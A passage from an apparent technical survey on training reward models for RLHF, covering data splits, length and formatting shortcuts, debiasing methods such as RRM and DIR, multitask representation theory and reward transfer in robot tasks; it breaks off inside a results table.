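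The experiments here give only indirect evidence on whether to spread labels over more prompts or collect more comparisons per prompt. Bao and colleagues found that extra pairs from the same five hypotheses led to overfitting, but those pairs contained no new judgments. Wen and colleagues compared 3,260 prompts labelled by people with 27,861 labelled by GPT-4o, both with about 12 comparisons per prompt. The small set gave the better reward model on all three of their tests, with 82.3% accuracy on real users' instructions against 74.3%, so having more than eight times as many prompts did not make up for poor labels. After the team filtered the GPT-4o labels and balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected responses, the large set matched the small one on users' instructions (82.6%) and beat it on RewardBench (91.7% against 89.7%). Neither project held the number of labels fixed while varying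 the number of comparisons per prompt, so the case for spreading labels over many prompts rests mainly on the statistics.

### Responses that share a beginning

Developers usually generate each response to a prompt independently. Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Generalization in RLHF*, proposed generating the responses as a tree. The language model writes an opening, branches into two continuations, branches again and so on, and each path from the root to a leaf is one full response. Many pairs of responses then share an opening and differ only later.

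The theory treats the possible responses to a single prompt as points in a network. Some links join responses that a pretrained model already represents as related, and others join responses that a labeller has compared. To estimate how much better one response is than another, the reward model has to follow a path of links between them, and each link adds uncertainty. The aim is to find the average uncertainty of this estimate for two random responses after n comparisons.

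The tree comes out ahead in one case, when responses are very diverse and the uncertainty along the links between related responses stays large, which Qiu and colleagues interpret as having limited preference data. Its advantage there grows in proportion to

$$\frac{(\log n)^{1-\alpha}}{\log\log n}$$

where α lies between 0 and 1 and describes how quickly uncertainty within a group of related responses falls as the groups get smaller. At n = 20,000 this expression is about 4.3 when α is close to 0 and only 1.4 when α is 0.5, and the theory leaves the constant in front of it unspecified. When the uncertainty along those links becomes very small, independent responses do better. In the remaining cases the two methods tie.

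The experiments covered chat, dialogue summaries and school maths, with roughly 20,000 pairs per task for each method. The team trained a reward model on each dataset, then used it to train a language model with reinforcement learning. The language models from the tree-based method won 74% of comparisons on chat, 63% on maths and 58% on summaries, an average of 65%.

GPT-4 both labelled the training pairs and judged the final responses, so the win rates may partly reflect better imitation of GPT-4's preferences. The methods also differed in ways besides the tree structure. For the tree responses, the sampling temperature (which controls randomness) varied with depth, and GPT-4 saw the shared opening as context, which directed its attention to the part that differed. The result is a reason to try trees, but the theory covers one prompt at a time, so it can't be used to decide how many prompts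 to collect.

### Splitting the data for testing

Developers can detect memorising only if the test prompts are new. Suppose each prompt has nine ranked responses, which give 36 pairs, and a developer holds out a random fifth of all pairs for testing. The chance that all 36 pairs from a given prompt are held out is 0.2³⁶, which is effectively zero, so every test prompt also appears in training.

If training and test pairs come from the same prompts, a model that had only stored the training pairs could answer many test pairs by chaining. For example, if the first response beat the third and the third beat the fifth, then the first beats the fifth. For rankings without errors, such chains determine about 68% of the test pairs. Guessing on the rest brings accuracy to about 84%, although the same model would score 50% on new prompts. Early stopping also fails, because validation accuracy keeps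 rising while the model memorises.

Putting all of a prompt's pairs on the same side of the train-test split keeps a reward model from being tested on prompts it saw in training. Near-duplicates need to stay together too, because one customer may send the same template hundreds of times with a different product name. Ouyang and colleagues deduplicated prompts that shared a long opening, kept at most 200 per user and split the data by user, so no user's prompts were in both the training and test sets.

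The number of test prompts also matters more than the number of test pairs, because a model's errors on the same prompt tend to be correlated. Wen and colleagues' test set has about 17,600 comparisons but only 2,492 prompts, so they also report how often a model gets every comparison on a prompt right. Their own reward model did so on 43.1% of users' instructions, while its accuracy on individual comparisons was 83.2%.

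Splitting data by prompt can still leave the same labellers in both the training and test sets. To test whether reward models generalise to new labellers, Ouyang and colleagues divided their labellers into five groups and trained models on four groups at a time. Accuracy was 72.4% for labellers whose choices were in the training data and 69.6% for the group left out. The small drop suggests that the models had mostly learned preferences the labellers shared, at least within a team hired and trained by one company.

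Splitting by source tests whether a model depends on the style of a particular dataset. Wen and colleagues tested leading reward models on prompts from public datasets and from real users, and most did worse on the users' prompts. One 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model scored 75.0% on the public prompts and 72.2% on the users'. The team attributes the lower scores to real instructions being less like the models' training data. But their own model, trained on real users' instructions, also did worse on the users' prompts (83.2%, against 85.7% on the public ones), so these prompts may simply be harder. A fair test by source needs a second model trained on the new source, to show what accuracy is possible there.

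The most demanding split holds out a whole task. Razin and colleagues' models, trained on maths, did no better than chance on chat and code. A split by prompt would have missed this failure, because the models would have passed a test on unseen maths prompts.

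## Features that score the response and ignore the prompt

Even a careful split by prompt won't catch a reward model that relies on response-only features such as length.

### Why the loss doesn't force the model to read the prompt

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) point out in *RRM* that if the preferred response is the longer one in 80% of pairs, a reward model can get 80% of them right by counting tokens. Both responses to a prompt are also normally on topic, so the model rarely has to check whether a response belongs to its prompt.

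Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, add that nearly every preference pair has its own two responses. If each response appears with only one prompt, the loss can't tell a model that reads the prompt from one that doesn't. Take any reward model r, write x(y) for the one prompt that goes with response y, and define

$$s(y) = r(x(y),\,y)$$

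The new model s takes only the response as input, but it gives every training pair the same reward gap as r, so it has the same loss. A real network can't look up the missing prompt, but it can often infer it from the response. For example, an answer about leaf pigments reveals most of its question. Only data that compares the same two responses under different prompts, with different winners, would rule s out.

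Pooling tasks can make the problem worse. Suppose ten tasks of equal size each have their own quality feature, such as correctness for code or coverage for summaries. In every pair, the preferred response is one unit better on its task's feature. It is also one unit longer in 80% of pairs and one unit shorter in the rest. Training is set up as in the ten-pair memorising example.

After one step, the length weight is 0.3 and each quality weight is 0.05, because every pair updates the length weight but only a tenth of the pairs update any one quality weight. The pooled model then ranks the longer response first in every pair, and it doesn't correctly rank the pairs where the shorter response is preferred until step 38. A separate model for one of the tasks has a quality weight of 0.5 and a length weight of 0.3 after its first step, so it already ranks every pair correctly.

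If all ten tasks shared one quality feature, the pooled model would learn exactly as the separate model does. Pooling strengthens any feature that points the same way in most tasks. Response-only features have an advantage because the network can compute length or politeness the same way for a summary and a piece of code, whereas checking whether each does what the prompt asked may involve quite different computations.

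### Swapping the prompt

Mao and colleagues tested how much the prompt matters to QRM-Llama3-8B, an open reward model. They took response pairs from two of its training datasets, replaced each pair's prompt with others from the same dataset, and recomputed the reward gap between the two responses. The gaps stayed centred near their original values.

On these pairs, the prompt evidently contributed little to the model's preference. This doesn't prove that the model relies on length or any other bad cue, since a response with an arithmetic slip is worse than a correct one under almost any prompt. It also isn't obvious what the right gap between the scores would be, because a random prompt makes both responses irrelevant, which never happens in ordinary training pairs.

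To measure the contribution, Mao and colleagues treat the reward as a sum of two parts, one that depends on the response alone and one that depends on the prompt as well. Write g(x) for the reward gap between two fixed responses under prompt x. The prompt-free part of the gap is a single number c, the same under every prompt, chosen so that

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma(g(x)-c)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

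The remainder, g(x) − c, is the prompt-related part. Averaged over prompts, it favours neither response.

Suppose two prompts are equally likely, and the gap is 3 under the first and −1 under the second. Then c = 1, because the remainders are +2 and −2, and σ(2) + σ(−2) = 0.88 + 0.12 = 1. The model has a general preference for the first response, with probability σ(1) = 73%, and the prompt raises or lowers the gap by 2. If the gap had been 3 under both prompts, c would be 3 and the prompt would have no effect.

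In this example c is the average gap, but that isn't true in general. Mao and colleagues give an extreme case. On one prompt in a thousand, the first response scores a million and the second scores 0. On all other prompts, the first scores 0 and the second scores 1. The average scores are 1,000 and 0.999, so the first response looks far better, although the second wins 99.9% of the time. Under the condition above, c is about −1, which correctly ranks the second response higher, because the logistic function limits how much any single prompt can count.

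The condition comes from information theory. The team requires the prompt-related preference to carry no information about the prompt-free one and, subject to that, to have as much entropy as possible. They prove that this choice of c meets both requirements. The average falls steadily as c rises, so a binary search finds c without training a second model.

The hard part is deciding which prompts to average over. In principle, each prompt should count in proportion to how likely it was to produce these two responses. Developers can compute this likelihood if they have the language model that wrote the responses. Otherwise, they give the original prompt a fixed weight p and divide the rest equally among a sample of other prompts. The choice of p can change c a good deal. If the gap of 3 is for the original prompt, raising p from 0.5 to 0.9 raises c from 1 to about 2.8. At p = 1, the whole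 gap counts as prompt-free.

### Training on pairs with a small prompt-free gap

Mao and colleagues use the prompt-free score c to decide which pairs to train on. In each batch, they compute how much c favours the preferred response. They train on the pairs where this gap is small or negative, as judged by a moving threshold, and return the others to be considered again a limited number of times. If a model has started to favour long responses, it trains most often on pairs where the shorter response was preferred, and these reduce the weight it gives to length.

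They first tested this on a dataset they had deliberately biased so that the preferred response was longer in 80% of pairs. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 50.6% on RewardBench after ordinary training and 55.8% with their method. These are means of three runs, with a standard deviation of about one point, so the gain is probably real. The resulting model was still poor, scoring 31.1% on the "Chat Hard" pairs, which contain wrong answers designed to be tempting. That is well below the 50% expected from guessing.

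The team built a second dataset in which the preferred response depended on the prompt. For half of the original pairs, they added a copy with the label reversed and an extra instruction in the prompt. The instruction asked for the shortest possible response if the original winner was longer, and for the longest possible response if it was shorter. The same two responses then appeared under two prompts with opposite labels, so a model could fit both copies only by using the prompt.

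Ordinary training on this mixture gave a RewardBench average of 46.4%, compared with 52.0% without the reversed pairs. The model had developed a general preference for the responses that originally lost. With prioritised training, the score was 51.6%. The team reports that the method favoured the original pairs, which were harder to learn than the reversed ones. The recovery therefore shows that the method protected the model from the reversed pairs. It's unclear whether the model learned to follow the length instructions, since RewardBench doesn't test that.

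Mao and colleagues acknowledge that adding two parts may not suit every reward model, so their estimates of the parts can be wrong. For this reason, they don't use the prompt-related part as a score. They also simulated a reward in which length multiplied the prompt-related part instead of adding to it. Most pairs with shorter winners still had the smaller estimated c, so the method would still have chosen mostly the right pairs.

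### Borrowing responses from other prompts

RRM (robust reward model) changes the data instead. For each prompt, it adds the preferred and rejected responses from two other randomly chosen prompts, which gives six responses and 14 new pairs. When only one response in a pair was written for the prompt, that response is labeled as preferred. When neither was, the pair is labeled a tie.

A response borrowed from another prompt is as likely as any other to be long, flattering or full of bold type, so these cues no longer predict the winner in the new pairs. A scorer that ignores the prompt also can't fit these pairs. The leaf answer wins under the leaf prompt and the tax answer wins under the tax prompt, so any gap between their scores that lowers the loss on one pair raises it on the other. The total loss is lowest when the two scores are equal, which gives a loss of 0.69 on each pair.

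The new pairs don't rule out every use of length, though. A network could prefer on-topic responses and use length only to choose among them. This rule fits most of the original pairs, all the new pairs where only one response was borrowed, and the ties, where both responses are off topic. A simple additive score couldn't ignore length only for off-topic responses, so the ties should help, but a large network is flexible enough to do so.

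Liu, Xiong and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model with and without the new pairs. Adding the pairs raised RewardBench accuracy from 80.61% to 84.15%. They also used each reward model to help train a language model with DPO. The language model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of responses to instructions, was 33.46% without the new pairs and 52.49% with them. Their reward model takes both responses at once and predicts the winner, so these figures don't show that the method works for models that score each response separately. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) also reports that RRM's borrowed responses are effective.

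Mao and colleagues provide the missing comparison for scalar models. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 300,000 general preference pairs in three ways and measured accuracy on RewardBench:

| Training | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| RRM | 0.95 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Small prompt-free gaps first | 0.96 | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.82 |

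The order was the same for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model (0.66, 0.70 and 0.75). In best-of-32 sampling with reward models trained on a smaller dataset, the length-adjusted win rates were 35.8%, 41.1% and 44.7%. Without the adjustment, RRM (44.9%) was no better than ordinary training (45.1%), which suggests that much of RRM's gain in the adjusted rate came from choosing shorter responses.

Mao and colleagues attribute their lead over RRM to training only on real preferences, because mismatched pairs can disturb what the model learns from the real ones. That is plausible, but extra training on hard pairs might also explain the lead. When the original prompt gets most of the weight, c is close to the whole gap, so choosing pairs with a small c is nearly the same as choosing pairs the model still gets wrong or barely gets right. The baselines were ordinary training and RRM, so the comparison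 can't separate the two explanations.

RRM also assumes that even the rejected response is acceptable for its own prompt. If a user asks for help with a crime and the rejected response provides it, a refusal taken from another prompt would usually be the better reply, but RRM labels the harmful answer as preferred.

### Removing a bias that developers can name

Length is easy to measure, so developers can subtract a penalty for it during reinforcement learning, but a flat penalty also applies when the prompt needs a long answer. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method called DIR that acts on the reward model's hidden representation instead.

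DIR adds a small classifier to the reward model during training. The classifier receives the difference between the two hidden representations, which is the d of the one-step update, and tries to predict whether the preferred response is the longer one. The reward model then trains on

$$L = L_{\text{preference}} + \lambda\,\hat{I}(d;\,b)$$

where b records which response is longer, Î is an estimate, based on the classifier, of how much information d carries about b, and λ sets the strength of the second term. The classifier and the reward model take turns, so the classifier keeps looking for traces of length while the reward model learns to remove them. If d carries no information about b, the reward gap can't carry any either, because the gap depends only on d. Earlier methods mostly penalised the linear correlation between reward and length, which misses more complicated relationships.

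Li and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter Llama reward models on 80,000 Skywork pairs. On RM-Bench, a test with responses in different styles, the correlation between score and length was 0.533 after ordinary training and 0.468 with DIR. DIR had the lowest correlation of the methods they compared, but the reduction was modest. Ordinary training produced a strong correlation even though the preferred texts in the training data were shorter on average (623 tokens against 707, counting the prompt). The preference for length may have come from the pretrained model, or the longer responses on RM-Bench may have been better.

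After reinforcement learning with the DIR reward model, the language model averaged 66.2 on nine benchmarks. It averaged 63.3 with an ordinary reward model trained on the same Skywork data without debiasing, and 61.4 with a flat length penalty. Three of the benchmarks account for nearly 90% of DIR's lead over the ordinary reward model.

The method works more clearly on biases that the team planted. In one test, they added "Yes, you are right." to responses in 40% of the training data, choosing the preferred response 70% of the time. When the phrase appeared only in the rejected test responses, the ordinary model was 82.6% accurate and the DIR model 88.6%.

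In another test, 0.7% of the training pairs contained the same text with and without bold type, with the bold version marked as preferred. Another 1.4% did the same for lists. The ordinary model then preferred bold text 89.0% of the time and lists 92.5% of the time. DIR brought both figures close to 50%. A small number of pairs can have this large an effect because the two texts in each pair differ only in formatting, so nothing else can account for which one is marked as preferred.

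DIR needs a label for the bias on every pair, so it can't remove one that nobody has noticed. In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this limitation by rewarding relevance to the prompt. They train a decoder to reconstruct a representation of the prompt from the response alone. Each prompt in the decoder's training data has four responses by different writers, so quirks of style tend to cancel out and the decoder learns what the responses share. A large reconstruction error suggests a response has drifted from the prompt.

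During reward model training, this error strengthens the update on a pair when the preferred response is more relevant than the other, and weakens the update when the preferred response is less relevant. A 9-billion-parameter Gemma model's accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.22% to 86.83%.

The decoder is useful mainly for detecting superficial changes. It gave a preferred response a lower error than a stylistic rewrite of the same response 87.7% of the time, but it was close to chance at telling preferred responses from rejected ones. Refusals are a problem here too, because a polite refusal contains little of the harmful request and so looks off topic. Lu and colleagues therefore switch off the relevance signal when the preferred response has a much larger error than the rejected one.

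### Preferences stated in the prompt

Each RewardBench comparison is between two responses to the same prompt, so a good scorer can do well without seeing the prompt. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) introduces a test on which a scorer needs the prompt to do well.

They took questions from existing benchmarks and had language models write four answers to each, varying in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure. For each answer, a language model then wrote a new prompt that made it the only suitable one of the four. For a question about the meaning of "armed robbery", one prompt asks for a precise legal definition and is paired with a terse, formal answer. Another asks for an explanation for teenagers at a safety workshop and is paired with a long, casual one. Each prompt has two paraphrases. The full set has 1,097 questions, 4,388 answers and 13,164 prompts, including the paraphrases.

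Every response is the right choice under its own prompt and a wrong choice under the other three. A scorer that ignores the prompt and never gives ties would therefore get exactly half of the pairs right and pick the right response out of four a quarter of the time. It would also rank the responses identically under every paraphrase. The first row of the table gives these calculated values, and the other rows give Zhou and Li's results. Consistency is the share of cases in which all three phrasings of a prompt produced the same ranking of the four responses.

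| Model | Pairs | Best of four | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-blind scorer (calculated) | 50% | 25% | 100% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 69.97% | 49.16% | 57.95% |
| Qwen3-235B, ranking all four at once | 69.77% | 49.27% | 16.34% |
| Qwen2.5-7B as a verifier | 66.81% | 43.82% | 34.58% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, scoring one at a time | 52.51% | 29.15% | 42.26% |

The Skywork model clearly uses the prompt, but it picks the wrong response about half the time when choosing among four, which is the kind of choice best-of-N sampling requires. Size alone didn't help much. A general language model with 235 billion parameters did no better than the 8-billion-parameter reward model, and its rankings changed far more often when the wording changed. Consistency is meaningful only alongside accuracy, because a model that ignores the prompt can be perfectly consistent.

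Zhou and Li also compared two models from the Tulu 3 family. The explicit reward model got 62.68% of pairs right and the implicit one, trained with DPO, 55.38%. This agrees with the earlier finding that explicit models are usually more robust to changes of wording, although here the requested style changes, not just the wording of the request.

A reward model can score low on RMGAP without ignoring the prompt. It might read the request for a "semi-technical" answer and misjudge which response is semi-technical. Some prompts may also have more than one suitable answer, because language models wrote all the responses and tailored prompts, other language models did most of the checking, and people inspected only a fifth of the questions. Zhou and Li haven't tested whether a reward model that does better on RMGAP produces a better language model.

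### Response-only features worth keeping

Some response-only features, such as clear grammar, correct arithmetic and the absence of insults, make a response better under nearly every prompt, so a reward model should give them weight. If one answer is fluent and the other is garbled, a good reward model should prefer the fluent one by a similar margin whatever the prompt, and c will be large. Removing all response-only features would discard this information.

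*Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) gives some evidence that features of the response alone matter. Its reward model combines text representations with four measured features: response length, signs of refusal, toxicity, and similarity between prompt and response. Toxicity and similarity were more informative than length and refusal. A program can usually measure toxicity from the response alone, so a method that suppressed all response-only features would lose one of the two most informative features.

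The results on formatting are harder to interpret. When Li and colleagues removed the planted format-biased pairs before ordinary training, the bias was fixed, but accuracy fell by between 4 and 8 points on all four parts of their filtered RewardBench. DIR did better than ordinary training on three parts and worse on the fourth, where it scored 93.0% against 98.3%. Both methods may have removed something useful along with the bias, though it is odd that leaving out the planted pairs did so much harm, since they had false labels and made up only about 2% of the data.

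Benchmarks can also contain such cues. *UNMASK* (2026), which describes a tool for finding shortcuts in text datasets, examined the six parts of RewardBench 2. In the "Focus" part, nine of the ten strongest cues did not depend on particular words, and most of them were signs of length or formatting in rejected responses. A reward model that had learned to give low scores to long, heavily formatted text would gain points there without judging responses better. In the part on following precise instructions, none of the 95 cues the tool tested was significant. The training experiments in this section mostly used the original RewardBench, which may have cues of its own, so a gain or loss of a few points is weak evidence about whether a method removed the right features.

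A reward model can safely score a feature the same way under every prompt if people value that feature equally under every prompt. Fluency roughly meets this condition, but length doesn't, because it helps when a user asks for a thorough explanation and hurts when the user asks for one sentence. Developers can't use the prompt-free gap c to distinguish these cases, since it measures what the reward model prefers across prompts, and a biased model may favour length as consistently as a good one favours fluency. They need human judgments of the same responses under different prompts, but most preference datasets show each pair under only one.

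## Why sharing features saves data

Suppose a developer has 500 labelled examples for each of 100 tasks and wants to score responses on all of them. If each task has a separate model, each model learns from only 500 examples. If the tasks share features, a joint model can learn those features from all 50,000 examples, and each task's own 500 are needed only to set the weight of each feature. Most of the statistical theory on how much data this saves covers linear regression, where each label is a number instead of a choice between two responses.

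### Counting weights

Take T tasks with n examples each. Every input x is a list of d numbers (in this section d is a count, not the difference vector from the one-step update). The label for task t is

$$y = \theta_t \cdot x + \text{noise}, \qquad \theta_t = B\,w_t$$

The d × k matrix B is the same for every task. Its columns are the shared features, and w_t holds task t's k weights on them. All the vectors θ_t therefore lie in one k-dimensional subspace, where k is much smaller than d.

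In linear regression, estimating the weights adds an error of about the noise variance times the number of weights, divided by the number of examples. Counting weights gives the rates below, up to constants and logarithms. The example uses d = 1,000, k = 10, T = 100 and n = 500.

| Design | Weights to learn in the example | Error per task | Error in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models | 100,000 | d/n | 2 |
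| Shared features, own weights for each task | 11,000 | dk/(nT) + k/n | 0.22 |
| One weight vector for all tasks | 1,000 | d/(nT) + bias | 0.02 + bias |

An error of 2 is not a useful guarantee, because a model that always predicts zero has an error of 1 when signal and noise have equal variance. Also, 500 examples can't determine 1,000 weights, because infinitely many weight settings fit the examples exactly.

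With shared features, learning B contributes 0.20 to the error and learning the task's own weights contributes 0.02. Doubling the number of tasks to 200 would halve the error from learning B and bring the total to 0.12, with no extra examples for the original 100 tasks.

The single weight vector needs the least data, but it can't fit tasks that weight the features differently, such as tasks with opposed preferences. The resulting error, its bias, remains however much data there is. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, the bias is the average squared distance between the θ_t and their mean. Suppose every θ_t has length 1 and any two have an inner product of s. With many tasks, the bias is then about 1 − s. Unrelated tasks (s = 0) give a bias of 1, which is no better than always predicting zero. When s is 0.9, the bias is 0.1 and the total error is 0.12, compared with 0.22 for the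 shared-feature design. So with only 500 examples per task, ignoring small differences between tasks can be the better choice.

### When separate models catch up

If the tasks really do share a subspace, separate models never catch up in relative terms. Both errors fall in proportion to 1/n, and their ratio stays at

$$\frac{d}{dk/T + k} = \frac{1000}{110} \approx 9.1$$

A separate model needs about 4,500 examples per task to reach an error of 0.22, which the shared design reaches with 500. The absolute difference shrinks with more data. With 100,000 examples per task, the error is 0.01 for the separate model and 0.001 for the shared design, a difference few developers would notice.

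Real tasks probably share a subspace only approximately, so the shared design has some bias too. Separate models outperform it once n exceeds 890 divided by that bias, which is 17,800 examples per task for a bias of 0.05. The single vector has a bias of 0.1 and loses its advantage much sooner. The shared design outperforms it beyond 1,000 examples per task, and separate models do so beyond 9,900.

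A developer may also learn the features on old tasks, freeze them and fit only k weights on a new task. In *Provable Meta-Learning of Linear Representations*, Tripuraneni, Jin and Jordan (2020) bound the error by δ² + k/m, where m is the number of examples from the new task and δ measures how far the learned features are from the true ones. More examples from the new task don't reduce δ². If δ² is 0.2, as in the example, a model trained on the new task alone catches up at about 5,000 examples, and with more examples the frozen features do worse than training on the new task alone. Tripuraneni and colleagues connect this to the negative transfer that practitioners see in deep learning. The frozen reward models that Yang and colleagues trained may have hit a similar limit, since ten times as many preference pairs barely improved them. Training the features further on the new task can remove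 the limit, but it means learning more weights.

### What the theorems assume

Du, Hu and colleagues (2020) prove the shared-feature rate for a new task, after learning B from T others, in *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably*. Their theorem requires n to be well above d in every training task. The example has 500 examples and 1,000 inputs, so the theorem does not guarantee the 0.22 calculated from the rate. The condition also means that separate models could already learn the training tasks reasonably well, so the saving is mainly on the new task, which needs on the order of k examples instead of d.

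With enough tasks, Tripuraneni and colleagues can recover the shared features from a handful of examples per task, too few to learn any single task on its own. They weight each input's outer product xxᵀ by the squared label y², average over all examples from all tasks, and take the k directions in which the result is largest. This works because inputs that lie along a shared feature tend to produce large labels, positive or negative, in the tasks that use it.

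The tradeoff is a larger bound, dk²/(nT) + k/n when the new task also has n examples. In the example with 100 tasks, this bound is 2.02, no better than for separate models. With 1,000 tasks, it falls to 0.22. The two results differ mostly because Du and colleagues' smaller figure is an average over new tasks whose weights point in all directions of the subspace. For one particular new task, their bound can also be up to k times larger, because that task may depend mainly on the feature that the training tasks estimated least accurately.

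Both theorems need diverse training tasks. If none of the tasks gives any weight to politeness, their labels contain no information about how to measure it, and pooling them doesn't help a new task that depends on it. Du and colleagues also require at least twice as many tasks as shared features. A developer who pools helpfulness, safety and coding has three tasks, so the theorem would cover only one shared feature. Diversity matters less for error on the training tasks themselves, which an intermediate step in Du and colleagues' proof bounds in total across the training examples without assuming diverse tasks.

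Tripuraneni and colleagues show that for some sets of tasks, no method can reduce the squared error of the learned features below the order of dk/(nT), which is 0.2 here.

The theory fits neural networks less well than these linear models. Du and colleagues extend their result to nonlinear features by replacing dk with a measure of how complex the features can be, but the extension assumes that all tasks draw their inputs from the same distribution, and summaries and computer code clearly come from different ones. A reward model also starts from a pretrained model that already supplies many useful features, so the relevant d covers only what remains to be learned, and nobody knows how large that is.

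### From regression to preference pairs

The linear structure also holds for preference pairs. If u is the difference between the hidden representations of the preferred and rejected responses, the reward gap on task t is θ_t · u, and the θ_t can share a subspace exactly as before. However, each label provides a different amount of information.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the information a comparison gives about the gap is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the choice. At a gap of zero this is 0.25, so one comparison gives as much information as a numerical rating with a noise variance of 4. At a gap of 3 it is 0.045, equivalent to a noise variance of 22. Lopsided pairs are easy to label correctly but contribute little to estimating the weights. A developer therefore needs at least four times as many comparisons as ratings with a noise variance of 1, although real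 ratings also have problems, as Ziegler and colleagues found. With only 500 pairs for 1,000 inputs, a separate model can also usually memorise every label, including the wrong ones.

An older theorem, from *The Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning* (Maurer, Pontil and Romera-Paredes, 2015), covers the Bradley–Terry loss directly if the scores are bounded and each pair counts as one input, represented by u. The theorem applies to any bounded loss that changes by at most a constant times the change in the prediction. It compares the learned model with the best possible model that uses shared features of the chosen kind. It holds even if the tasks don't share features, but if sharing suits them poorly, both models do badly.

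This generality makes the rates slower. On the training tasks, the error from learning the features typically falls as 1/√(nT) and the error from learning the task weights as 1/√n, so halving the error takes four times the data. For new tasks, part of the bound depends only on the number of training tasks, so more examples per task don't reduce it. With 100 tasks and 95% confidence, one term in that part is 0.59, for a loss between 0 and 1. Du and colleagues note that some such dependence is unavoidable if the only assumption is that old and new tasks come from the same source. They avoid this dependence by assuming that the tasks are diverse and share a common subspace.

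*Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Tran, Wan and colleagues, 2026) proves the theorem closest to the case of preference pairs with a shared subspace. In its setting, people or agents choose among several options with softmax probabilities, which is the Bradley–Terry model when there are only two options. The probabilities are determined by the entries of a table with a row for each task and columns for the options in each situation. The table has rank at most k, meaning that every row is a mixture of the same k patterns. The theorem shows that the total error in the table shrinks roughly as √(k/N) divided by a constant, where N is the number of observed choices and the constant measures how well the tasks cover one another's gaps. A row can have blanks if other rows fill in the patterns it needs.

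The constants grow exponentially with the largest entry allowed in the table, again because lopsided choices carry little information. The theorem also treats every situation as a separate column, so it can't be used to predict a preference between two responses that were never compared in any task. A reward model still depends on its hidden representation for that prediction.

### Learning rewards from behaviour

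Tran and colleagues also tested the idea with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's reward from its actions instead of from preference pairs. In FourRooms, the agents collect coloured objects in a small building and differ in how they value the colours. In Highway, drivers differ in their attitudes to speed, collisions, following distance and changing lanes. In RecSim, simulated users of a recommendation service get tired of a topic after enough clicks.

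The team's low-rank method learns four patterns of choice from all the agents together, along with each agent's weight on each pattern. It then converts the patterns into rewards. The team tested whether the method could recover an agent's rewards in states that only other agents had visited. A model fitted to that agent alone has no direct evidence about those states.

The figures below are correlations between recovered and true rewards in those unvisited states. The two comparison methods group agents into clusters that share a reward. Using a single cluster amounts to naive pooling, and using as many clusters as agents is close to fitting a separate model for each agent.

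| Decisions per task | Method | Highway | FourRooms | RecSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | One cluster | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 100 | As many clusters as agents | −0.17 | 0.34 | 0.13 |
| 100 | Low-rank | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| 10,000 | One cluster | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| 10,000 | As many clusters as agents | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| 10,000 | Low-rank | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

The results largely match the predicted rates. The low-rank method performed best at every amount of data in all three domains. Naive pooling still performed poorly with a hundred times more data, because the agents want different things and their average reward describes none of them. Per-task methods improved a lot with more data and nearly matched the low-rank method on Highway at 10,000 decisions, where ordinary driving eventually takes each agent through most situations. In the other two domains, an agent's own preferences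 keep it away from parts of the environment, so extra data mostly repeats what it has already done.

Error depends on which agents supply the data as well as how much they supply. For selected states, Tran and colleagues deleted observations from the agents that contributed most to one direction of the shared subspace. For other states, they deleted the same number of observations without regard to direction. The extra error appeared mainly in the targeted direction and grew with the number of deletions, which supports the diversity condition in the theorems.

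One result fits the rates less well. Increasing the number of agents from 8 to 128, with 100 or 500 decisions each, changed the low-rank method's correlations by less than 0.05, although each agent's share of the data needed to learn the shared patterns should have fallen sixteenfold. Perhaps eight agents were enough to learn four patterns, and the remaining error came from other steps. For agents added after the patterns were frozen, correlations were about 0.15 higher when the patterns had been learned from 128 agents instead of 8.

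The design of these experiments favours the low-rank method, since every true reward was a weighted sum of the same four features. Setting the number of patterns too low made the results worse only gradually, and setting it too high did no harm. Nobody has yet run the same comparison on real behaviour or on people's preferences between texts.

### Transfer to a new robot task

In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) used preference pairs between recorded movements of simulated robot arms. Their reward is the inner product of two vectors. A trained network computes the first from the movement, and a frozen language model computes the second from a description of the task, such as "push the cube". The first vector contains features shared across tasks, and the second contains the task's weights on those features. A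 new task needs no examples if its description gives the right weights.

The main transfer test used 2,000 training pairs from each of three tasks: pushing an object, pushing it around a wall, and picking it up and placing it with a wall in the way. The held-out task was picking and placing without the wall. A pooled model with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss ranked 54.7% of the new task's pairs correctly, barely above chance.

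ReCouPLe adds a reason to each preference, such as a firm grasp on the way to the goal. The language model turns the reason into a direction, and the method splits the movement's vector into a part along that direction and a remainder. It trains the first part to account for the preference. One variant trains the remainder to contribute equally to both scores, and a looser one trains it only to contribute less to the gap between them than the reason does. The two variants reached 66.3% and 62.7% on the new task, respectively. Using the reasons as an extra training signal, without the split, gave 55.3%.

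All these figures are low partly because the models hadn't mastered the most similar training task, picking and placing with the wall. On unseen pairs from that task, the pooled model was right 57.7% of the time and ReCouPLe about 65%. The stricter variant did about as well on the new task as on this one, so the little it had learned transferred almost completely.

A second experiment shows a benefit of pooling that the error rates leave out. The robot had to handle the larger of two cubes. In training, the larger cube was always red for picking and pulling and always blue for pushing and placing. The test swapped the colours, so a model that had learned colour instead of size would choose the wrong cube. These are the accuracies for models that worked from camera images:

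| Task, colours swapped | Separate models | Pooled over four tasks | ReCouPLe, stricter variant |
|---|---|---|---|
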